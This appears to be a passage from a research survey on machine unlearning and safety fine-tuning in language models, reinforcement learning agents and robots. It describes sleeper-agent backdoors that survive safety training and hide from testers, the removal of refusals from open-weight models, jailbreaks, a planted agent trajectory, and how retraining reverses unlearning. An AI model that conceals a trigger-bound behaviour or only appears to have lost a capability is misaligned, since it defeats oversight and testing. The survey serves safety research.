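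*Minionese* (2026) summarizes two other refinements from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found that whole families of directions can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it, so a model may answer a jailbreak prompt while its activations still mark the request as harmful. A company could in principle use that signal to catch harmful answers when refusal fails.

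### Facts stay put while refusal moves

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with their post-trained versions. To locate facts, they gave a model a true statement, such as that Paris is in France, and a false one, such as that Seattle is in France. They then copied individual activations from the first run into the second and recorded which ones shifted the model's judgment from false toward true. Repeating this over many pairs showed the layers and words at which activations affected that judgment.

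The maps for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and its chat version were nearly identical, with correlations between 0.98 and 0.998 on seven sets of statements. These correlations slightly overstate the similarity because the scoring set all weak effects to zero. Scores at individual positions differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Still, activations copied from the base model almost always worked in the chat model, so the later training had not replaced the original way of representing these facts. Copying from the chat model to the base model often failed, which suggests that the chat model had developed additional representations.

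By contrast, the refusal direction that Du and colleagues found in the base model, which already refused 21% of harmful requests, had little in common with the chat model's. Adding the chat model's own direction made the chat model refuse all of 100 harmless requests. It refused 98% with the direction from an intermediate version, which had received only ordinary fine-tuning, but only 8% with the base model's direction. The base model's direction worked fairly well on the intermediate version, which refused 85%.

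Safety fine-tuning substantially changes refusal but leaves facts stored in roughly the same places. The experiment tested only simple facts about cities, numbers and translations, which nobody was trying to remove. It therefore shows what ordinary later training does by default, but not what deliberate unlearning could do. It also didn't test skills, which may not have a location that researchers can map in this way.

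### A behavior that survived safety training

Hidden habits are harder for safety training to remove than open ones. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved well until a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and then misbehaved. This triggered misbehavior could persist through ordinary fine-tuning on good behavior, RLHF, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that provoke bad behavior and train the model to respond well to them.

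Adversarial training sometimes backfired by teaching models to recognize their trigger more precisely. They then behaved well on the prompts that testers had invented but kept the unwanted behavior when the real trigger appeared. A developer who looked only at the test results would have thought the models were safe.

The objectives help explain the failure. When the trigger is absent, the model already gives good answers, so training on good answers has almost nothing to correct. Penalizing bad answers does not solve this by itself, because the developer still needs examples of the bad behavior and may not know what triggers it. Even a complete set of examples may not be enough, as Pawelczyk and colleagues found with poisoned data.

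There has been some progress since. The adversarial version of LIRA, which works on a model's internal pathways and not just its answers, greatly reduced a planted habit of writing insecure code, and it did so without using the real trigger.

### Is unlearning safety fine-tuning under another name?

There is a strong case that unlearning harmful responses is the same thing as safety fine-tuning. NPO is DPO without the preferred response. Yao's team got good results by adding a refusal back in, as did Safe Unlearning. Researchers evaluate all of these methods by counting harmful answers, as they do for safety fine-tuning. Yoon and colleagues would call these methods suppression or alignment.

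The main objection is that penalizing harmful answers does something that rewarding refusals does not. In the Safe Unlearning experiment on Vicuna, most jailbreaks still worked after training without the penalty, and few did after training with it. A developer who only trains refusals would miss this large practical benefit. But both methods change what a model tends to do, and the difference in their results is not evidence that either one removes an ability.

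Atil and colleagues are more optimistic and see the two practices as complementary. In their view, safety training reduces toxic behavior, and unlearning can then weaken the internal directions that make toxicity possible. This would fill the gap found in the GPT-2 study. They attempt it with their toxicity loss.

However, that loss moves activations away from toxic directions, which is also what DPO did in GPT-2, where the toxic vectors survived. A loss on activations can likewise be reduced by bypassing such vectors without removing them. To show that their method removes more of the underlying toxicity than DPO does, Atil's team would have to retrain the treated models on toxic text and compare how quickly toxicity returned after DPO, after unlearning, and after both. Their proposal is reasonable but still lacks this evidence, because they measured toxicity and general knowledge only in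 models that had not been retrained this way.

The most pessimistic view is that neither safety fine-tuning nor unlearning removes anything from a model. Sondej and colleagues come close to this view. They describe DPO and RLHF as hiding dangerous knowledge, and note that attackers can easily reverse even specialized unlearning. Much of the evidence supports them. For example, brief retraining undid both RMU and Tang and Khanna's treatment of deception.

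The reassembly argument from Barez and colleagues supports the same conclusion, as do the doubts about dual-use subjects in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. But these are objections to the choice of what to unlearn. Better algorithms alone cannot resolve them, because the objections would apply even to a method that perfectly erased everything in its forget set.

The claim that nothing gets removed is too strong if taken literally, because distillation into a fresh network and selective gradient masking sometimes made a target about as hard to restore as if the model had learned little or nothing of it. Distillation rebuilds the network, and gradient masking controls where it learns in the first place. The failures mostly come from briefly training an existing network on its outputs or activations, and they look much alike whether the developer called the training unlearning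 or safety fine-tuning. How hard a change is to reverse is therefore a much better guide to its depth than the label.

### Hosted models and downloadable ones

For a model that users can reach only through a company's interface, the distinction matters little as long as the harmful behavior does not return. Safety fine-tuning also has some advantages in this setting. A refusal tells the user what happened, whereas an unlearned model may output a string of line breaks, which makes the product look broken. A model that still understands a dangerous subject can also sometimes tell a toxicologist's question from a poisoner's. If jailbreaks are the main worry, it makes sense to add a penalty on harmful answers, whether the company calls that unlearning or safety fine-tuning.

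Work by Arditi and colleagues implies that people can remove refusals from downloadable models while leaving the models' other abilities largely intact. Safety fine-tuning therefore gives little lasting protection when a developer publishes the weights of a model with a dangerous skill. Unlearning would be much more useful here, but only if it survives retraining.

For toxic style, fine-tuning that suppresses the behavior without removing it may be enough, even in a downloadable model, because anyone determined to undo it could find abusive text elsewhere. That reasoning doesn't apply to a rare skill such as writing exploits, which is harder to find elsewhere.

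## How do reinforcement learning agents forget?

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error, and its training data may consist entirely of its own past attempts. At each step, the agent is in some state, such as a position in a maze. It chooses an action, such as turning left, and receives a numerical reward, which may be negative. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. Many agents also learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterward.

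### Why deletion is hard to define

A trained agent stores a policy rather than a list of the places it has visited. Deleting the record of an old attempt doesn't undo its effects, because each attempt changed the policy and so affected which data the agent collected next. For example, if a shopping site's agent learned from its 500th customer, it may have recommended different products to the 501st, who then clicked on different things.

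Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2026), in *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the retraining standard to cover this. Let A be the learning algorithm, z_1 to z_T the users it met in order, and z′ a dummy user whom the designer invents. An unlearning procedure U is exact if

U(A(z_1, …, z_T), z_t, z′) has the same distribution as A(z_1, …, z_(t−1), z′, z_(t+1), …, z_T)

The comparison is with a history in which the dummy took the deleted user's place and every later user interacted with whatever policy resulted. To avoid rerunning that history after each deletion request, the algorithm adds random noise to the running totals from which it computes its policy. When a user leaves, a weighted random draw determines whether to keep the noisy totals or restart training from some point. The chance of a restart is ρ√(2 log₂ T), where T is the number of users and ρ limits how much one user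 can affect the outcome. With a million users and ρ = 0.01, it is about 6%. A smaller ρ requires more noise, which makes the agent learn more slowly. The proof covers only problems small enough to list every state and action in a table.

*Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) applies a similar idea to a language-model agent in the middle of a session. It aims to make the agent match a copy that never saw the unwanted item. The two histories are identical until the item appears, so if it appeared after step 80 of 100, only the last 20 steps need redoing. This removes the item's effects from the session without changing the model's weights.

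### Forgetting an environment

In *Reinforcement Unlearning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of making an agent forget a whole environment, such as one maze or one person's home. Their motive was privacy, since a navigation agent might learn where restricted areas are. They set aside the retraining standard and defined forgetting an environment as "performing deterioratively in that environment" while performing as before in the others.

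Their first method, decremental reinforcement learning, lets the agent wander at random through the target environment and then fine-tunes it on what it encountered. If Q is the original value function and Q′ the new one, the loss is

L = average over target states of max_a Q′(s, a) + average over other states of max_a |Q′(s, a) − Q(s, a)|

Suppose the agent is at a junction where its estimates for four directions are 8, 5, 3 and 2, so it takes the first. The first term of the loss lowers the 8 until it reaches 5, then lowers both, and so on. Eventually the four estimates are nearly equal, and the agent's choice is close to arbitrary. The second term keeps the estimates for other environments unchanged.

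The second method, environment poisoning, teaches the agent a false map of the target environment instead of erasing the true one. The agent trains in an altered version of that environment, for example with fake obstacles or a moved goal. A second learning system chooses the alterations and is rewarded for changing the agent's policy in the target environment and for keeping the agent's performance high elsewhere.

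In a grid world, where the agent must reach a destination while avoiding obstacles, the first method raised the average number of steps in the target environment from 19.34 to 55.8 and lowered the reward from −44 to −273.5. Performance in the other environments changed little. Poisoning had similar effects and preserved performance better in some of the other environments. Both methods took about 20 seconds, compared with 199 for retraining. Ye and colleagues got similar results in a simulated home and a 3D maze.

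They also tested a film recommender, treating each user as a separate environment. Its accuracy for the user who asked to be forgotten fell from 92% to 69% with the first method and to 64% with the second, but stayed near 91% for everyone else. In a simulated aircraft landing, collisions tripled after unlearning, so an agent may be dangerous if it has to act again in an environment it has forgotten.

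### The maze that an agent never saw

Ye and colleagues also retrained an agent from scratch without the target environment. It still performed almost as well in that environment, because it had learned general rules, such as avoiding obstacles, from the others. They concluded that retraining doesn't achieve their objective, but one could equally read the result as a reason to doubt the objective.

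Suppose an agent solves a certain maze 95% of the time, and an agent trained on other mazes but never on this one solves it 70% of the time. Training on this maze therefore added 25 percentage points. If unlearning lowers the first agent's success rate by 90 points, to 5%, that agent is now much worse at the maze than one that never trained on it.

The agent may also reveal what its developer removed. To fail in the deleted maze while still solving unfamiliar ones, it has to distinguish that maze from the rest, so its weights must contain information about the maze that the retrained agent would lack. An outsider could look for the deleted maze by running the agent ten times in each of many mazes. An agent with a 70% success rate fails all ten attempts about six times in a million, while one with a 5% success rate does so 60% of the time. A maze where the agent fails all ten attempts is therefore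 very likely the deleted one. The agents that Ye and colleagues unlearned fit this pattern, since they still did well in five grids that were not part of their training.

Ye and colleagues argue that the randomness in the agent's behavior would stop an observer from reconstructing the environment. It may well hide the layout, but an observer could still tell that someone had asked for a deletion.

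Their definition makes more sense when the aim is to remove an ability. If the owner of a secure building doesn't want a robot to be able to find its way around, 5% is better than 70%. The robot should also be slow to relearn the building. Ye and colleagues mention that an agent can relearn a forgotten environment as if it were new, but they don't measure whether it does so faster than an agent that has never been there.

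### Environment inference

To check whether an agent had forgotten an environment, Ye and colleagues used environment inference, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct the environment from the agent's behavior. The attacker knows the possible states, actions, rewards and the agent's policy, but not how actions change the state, which depends on where the obstacles are. A genetic algorithm starts with random guesses at these rules, then repeatedly keeps the ones that best explain the policy, combines them and makes small random changes. In a five-by-five grid, the attack recovered about 50% of the environment before unlearning and 20% afterward.

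This test needs a retrained agent as a control. An agent that steers around an obstacle reveals the obstacle's position, even if it has never encountered that obstacle before. The retrained agent still moved efficiently through the target grid, so the attack would probably have recovered much of the layout from it too. The drop from 50% to 20% therefore shows that the unlearned agent moved less purposefully, but it is weak evidence about what the agent remembered.

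### Damage to similar environments

Unlearning one environment also harms performance in others like it. *Data Duplication* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that when training included an exact copy of the target environment, unlearning the target cut the agent's reward in the copy by about a fifth. With a near copy, the reward fell by about a tenth. An agent retrained without the target kept nearly all of its reward in both copies. A malicious user could exploit this by submitting a copy of someone else's environment and then asking the developer to delete the copy.

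This spillover is unwelcome when the goal is to make an agent forget one person's home, but a developer removing a skill would want it. A robot that has lost the ability to pick locks should also fail at locks it never practiced on. As in other tests for side effects, the retained environments should include those that most resemble the target but where the agent should still perform well.

### Forgetting recorded trajectories

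An offline agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded attempts, called trajectories. A hospital might train one on past treatments because it cannot let a half-trained agent experiment on patients. Deleting a trajectory doesn't alter the others, so retraining without it is well defined. In *TrajDeleter*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2024) formally adopt such retraining as the standard for forgetting, but in practice they follow Ye's team and count a trajectory as forgotten when the agent performs worse in its states.

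Their method has two phases. For 8,000 steps, it trains the policy π to raise

average over retained states of Q(s, π(s)) − λ · average over deleted states of Q(s, π(s))

where λ sets the weight on forgetting. This steers the agent toward poor actions in the deleted states and good ones elsewhere. The two goals can make training unstable, so for another 2,000 steps the method pulls the value estimates on the retained data back toward the original agent's.

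Gong and colleagues tested this on three simulated walking robots and six training algorithms, deleting 1% or 5% of the trajectories. Unlearning took just over three minutes, compared with more than three hours for retraining, and the robots' average rewards were within about 2% of those of retrained agents.

To check for forgetting, they fine-tune several copies of the original agent on the full data and record each copy's value estimates along a deleted trajectory. If the unlearned agent's estimates are statistically unusual by comparison, the trajectory counts as forgotten. By this test, the agents forgot 92.7%, 99.5% and 90.5% of the deleted trajectories in the three tasks.

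But the test only checks whether an agent differs from agents that learned the trajectory, not whether it resembles agents that didn't. The method directly lowers the estimates used in the test, so an agent passes easily even if its estimates fall below those of an agent that never learned the trajectory. In one setting, the test still flagged 7% to 10% of the deleted trajectories in agents retrained without them, but none after unlearning.

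With an algorithm called PLAS-P, the test flagged 41% to 61% of the deleted trajectories as still remembered in two of the three tasks. Unlearning probably did fail in those tasks. Gong and colleagues suggest that the test may be at fault because it has low recall for this algorithm, but low recall means that the test misses trajectories the agent did learn, which would make forgetting look more complete than it was.

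### Language-model agents

The term "reinforcement unlearning" has acquired a second meaning, in which reinforcement learning is the tool for making a language model forget facts. Much of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models on tasks. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt with reward r gets an advantage of

(r − group mean) / group standard deviation

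Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) bases the reward on whether an answer contains the forbidden information. All-or-nothing rewards like this can all be equal, for example when every attempt leaks the information. Every advantage is then zero and the model learns nothing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) tries to make such rewards more informative.

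Shi and Wang (2026), in *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents*, use GRPO to remove a sequence of actions. In their example, an attacker has trained a household agent to put an alarm clock on a desk and run the microwave along the way. Running a microwave is a legitimate action, so the agent needs to unlearn the sequence but still be able to run a microwave and put the clock on the desk.

The GiRPO method adds the unwanted trajectory to the group of real attempts as if the agent had just produced it, with a reward slightly below that of the worst real attempt. It computes the mean and standard deviation from the real attempts alone, and limits how negative the unwanted trajectory's advantage can be. Suppose four real attempts each earn 10 and the unwanted one gets 9.9. Ordinary GRPO would give the unwanted one an advantage of −2.0 and each real attempt +0.5, although no real attempt was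 better than the others. GiRPO gives the unwanted one −0.1 and the real attempts zero.

The main test used a model with 3 billion weights in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The target was one trajectory for each of 650 tasks that involve cleaning an object and putting it somewhere. The table gives percentages.

| Method | Success on cleaning tasks | Exact repeats of the unwanted trajectory | Success on other tasks |
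| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 91.5 | 33.9 | 87.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.9 | 0.2 | 76.6 |
| Negative preference optimization | 1.2 | 0.5 | 85.6 |
| Further GRPO training, with nothing to forget | 92.2 | 23.4 | 90.6 |
| GiRPO | 88.4 | 1.4 | 88.5 |

GiRPO clearly did best at the task Shi and Wang set. However, an agent can avoid an exact repeat by changing a single step, so it could pass while still running the microwave. A language model rated the trajectories' similarity at 83.0% on average before unlearning and 60.5% after. A better measure for a planted action would be how often it appears in any task.

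For a developer who wants to remove a skill, the most interesting row is negative preference optimization (NPO). Shi and Wang count it as a failure because the agent lost almost all of its ability to do the cleaning tasks, but it lost hardly any of its ability to do other chores. The same happened with tasks that involved heating or cooling an object. When the 100 target tasks came from all six types of chore, NPO lowered success on them by only 7 points and on the remaining tasks by 11. NPO could therefore target one kind of task but not particular tasks within a kind. Shi and Wang did not test how quickly the lost skills would return with retraining, so NPO may only have suppressed them.

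### Robots

Robot models usually learn by copying demonstrations instead of by trial and error, but they also learn a policy. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to remove each of ten skills, such as opening a drawer, from a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They used task-vector subtraction, which earlier researchers had used against toxicity.

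At a fixed strength, the method suppressed five skills while leaving the others working to some extent. It failed to suppress three more, and removing either of the remaining two destroyed all the other skills. The researchers then tuned the strength for the first five and tested the robot from new starting positions. The robot failed all 20 attempts at each target skill, but its other skills kept on average only 52% of their original success rate, ranging from 78% to 4% depending on the target. Robots are a demanding test of side effects because small errors add up over a long sequence of movements, as they do over the steps of a cyberattack. Subtracting three or more skills together left the robot unable to do anything. A relearning test on one skill suggested that the edit had only masked the skill and could be quickly reversed.

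*VLA-Forget* (2026) adds that editing only the part of the model that processes images may hide what triggers a behavior but leave the habit of movement intact, so its method edits the vision, language and action parts together. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also aims to remove recurring faulty behavior from the weights, so that the robot doesn't need correcting each time it runs.

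### What carries over to language models

For a language model trained by reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token or command, and the reward might depend on whether a program passes its tests. The grid-world result about retraining probably applies to language models too, because a model retrained without one environment still learns from the others. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, kept most of its exploit skill even though Moonshot had removed the security tasks from its training.

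As in the maze example, a developer could reward a model for failing at hacking tasks, but the model might only learn to recognize such tasks and fail at them. If it then did worse than a similar model that had never practiced hacking, that would suggest the training had suppressed the skill rather than removed it.

The methods are harder to transfer. Ye's team could assign each state to one environment, but a hacking task may begin with the same steps as a debugging task, such as listing files and reading code, so lowering the value of those states would harm performance on both tasks. GRPO also doesn't learn a value function, so the losses that Ye's and Gong's teams use would need an extra network to estimate one. The exact guarantees are even harder to transfer, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^5000 possible states after 1,000 tokens.

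Language models also start reinforcement learning with knowledge from pretraining, whereas a grid-world agent starts with none. Retraining a grid-world agent takes only about three minutes, so researchers can always check what an agent without the target experience would do. The same check for a large language model could require repeating all of its reinforcement learning.
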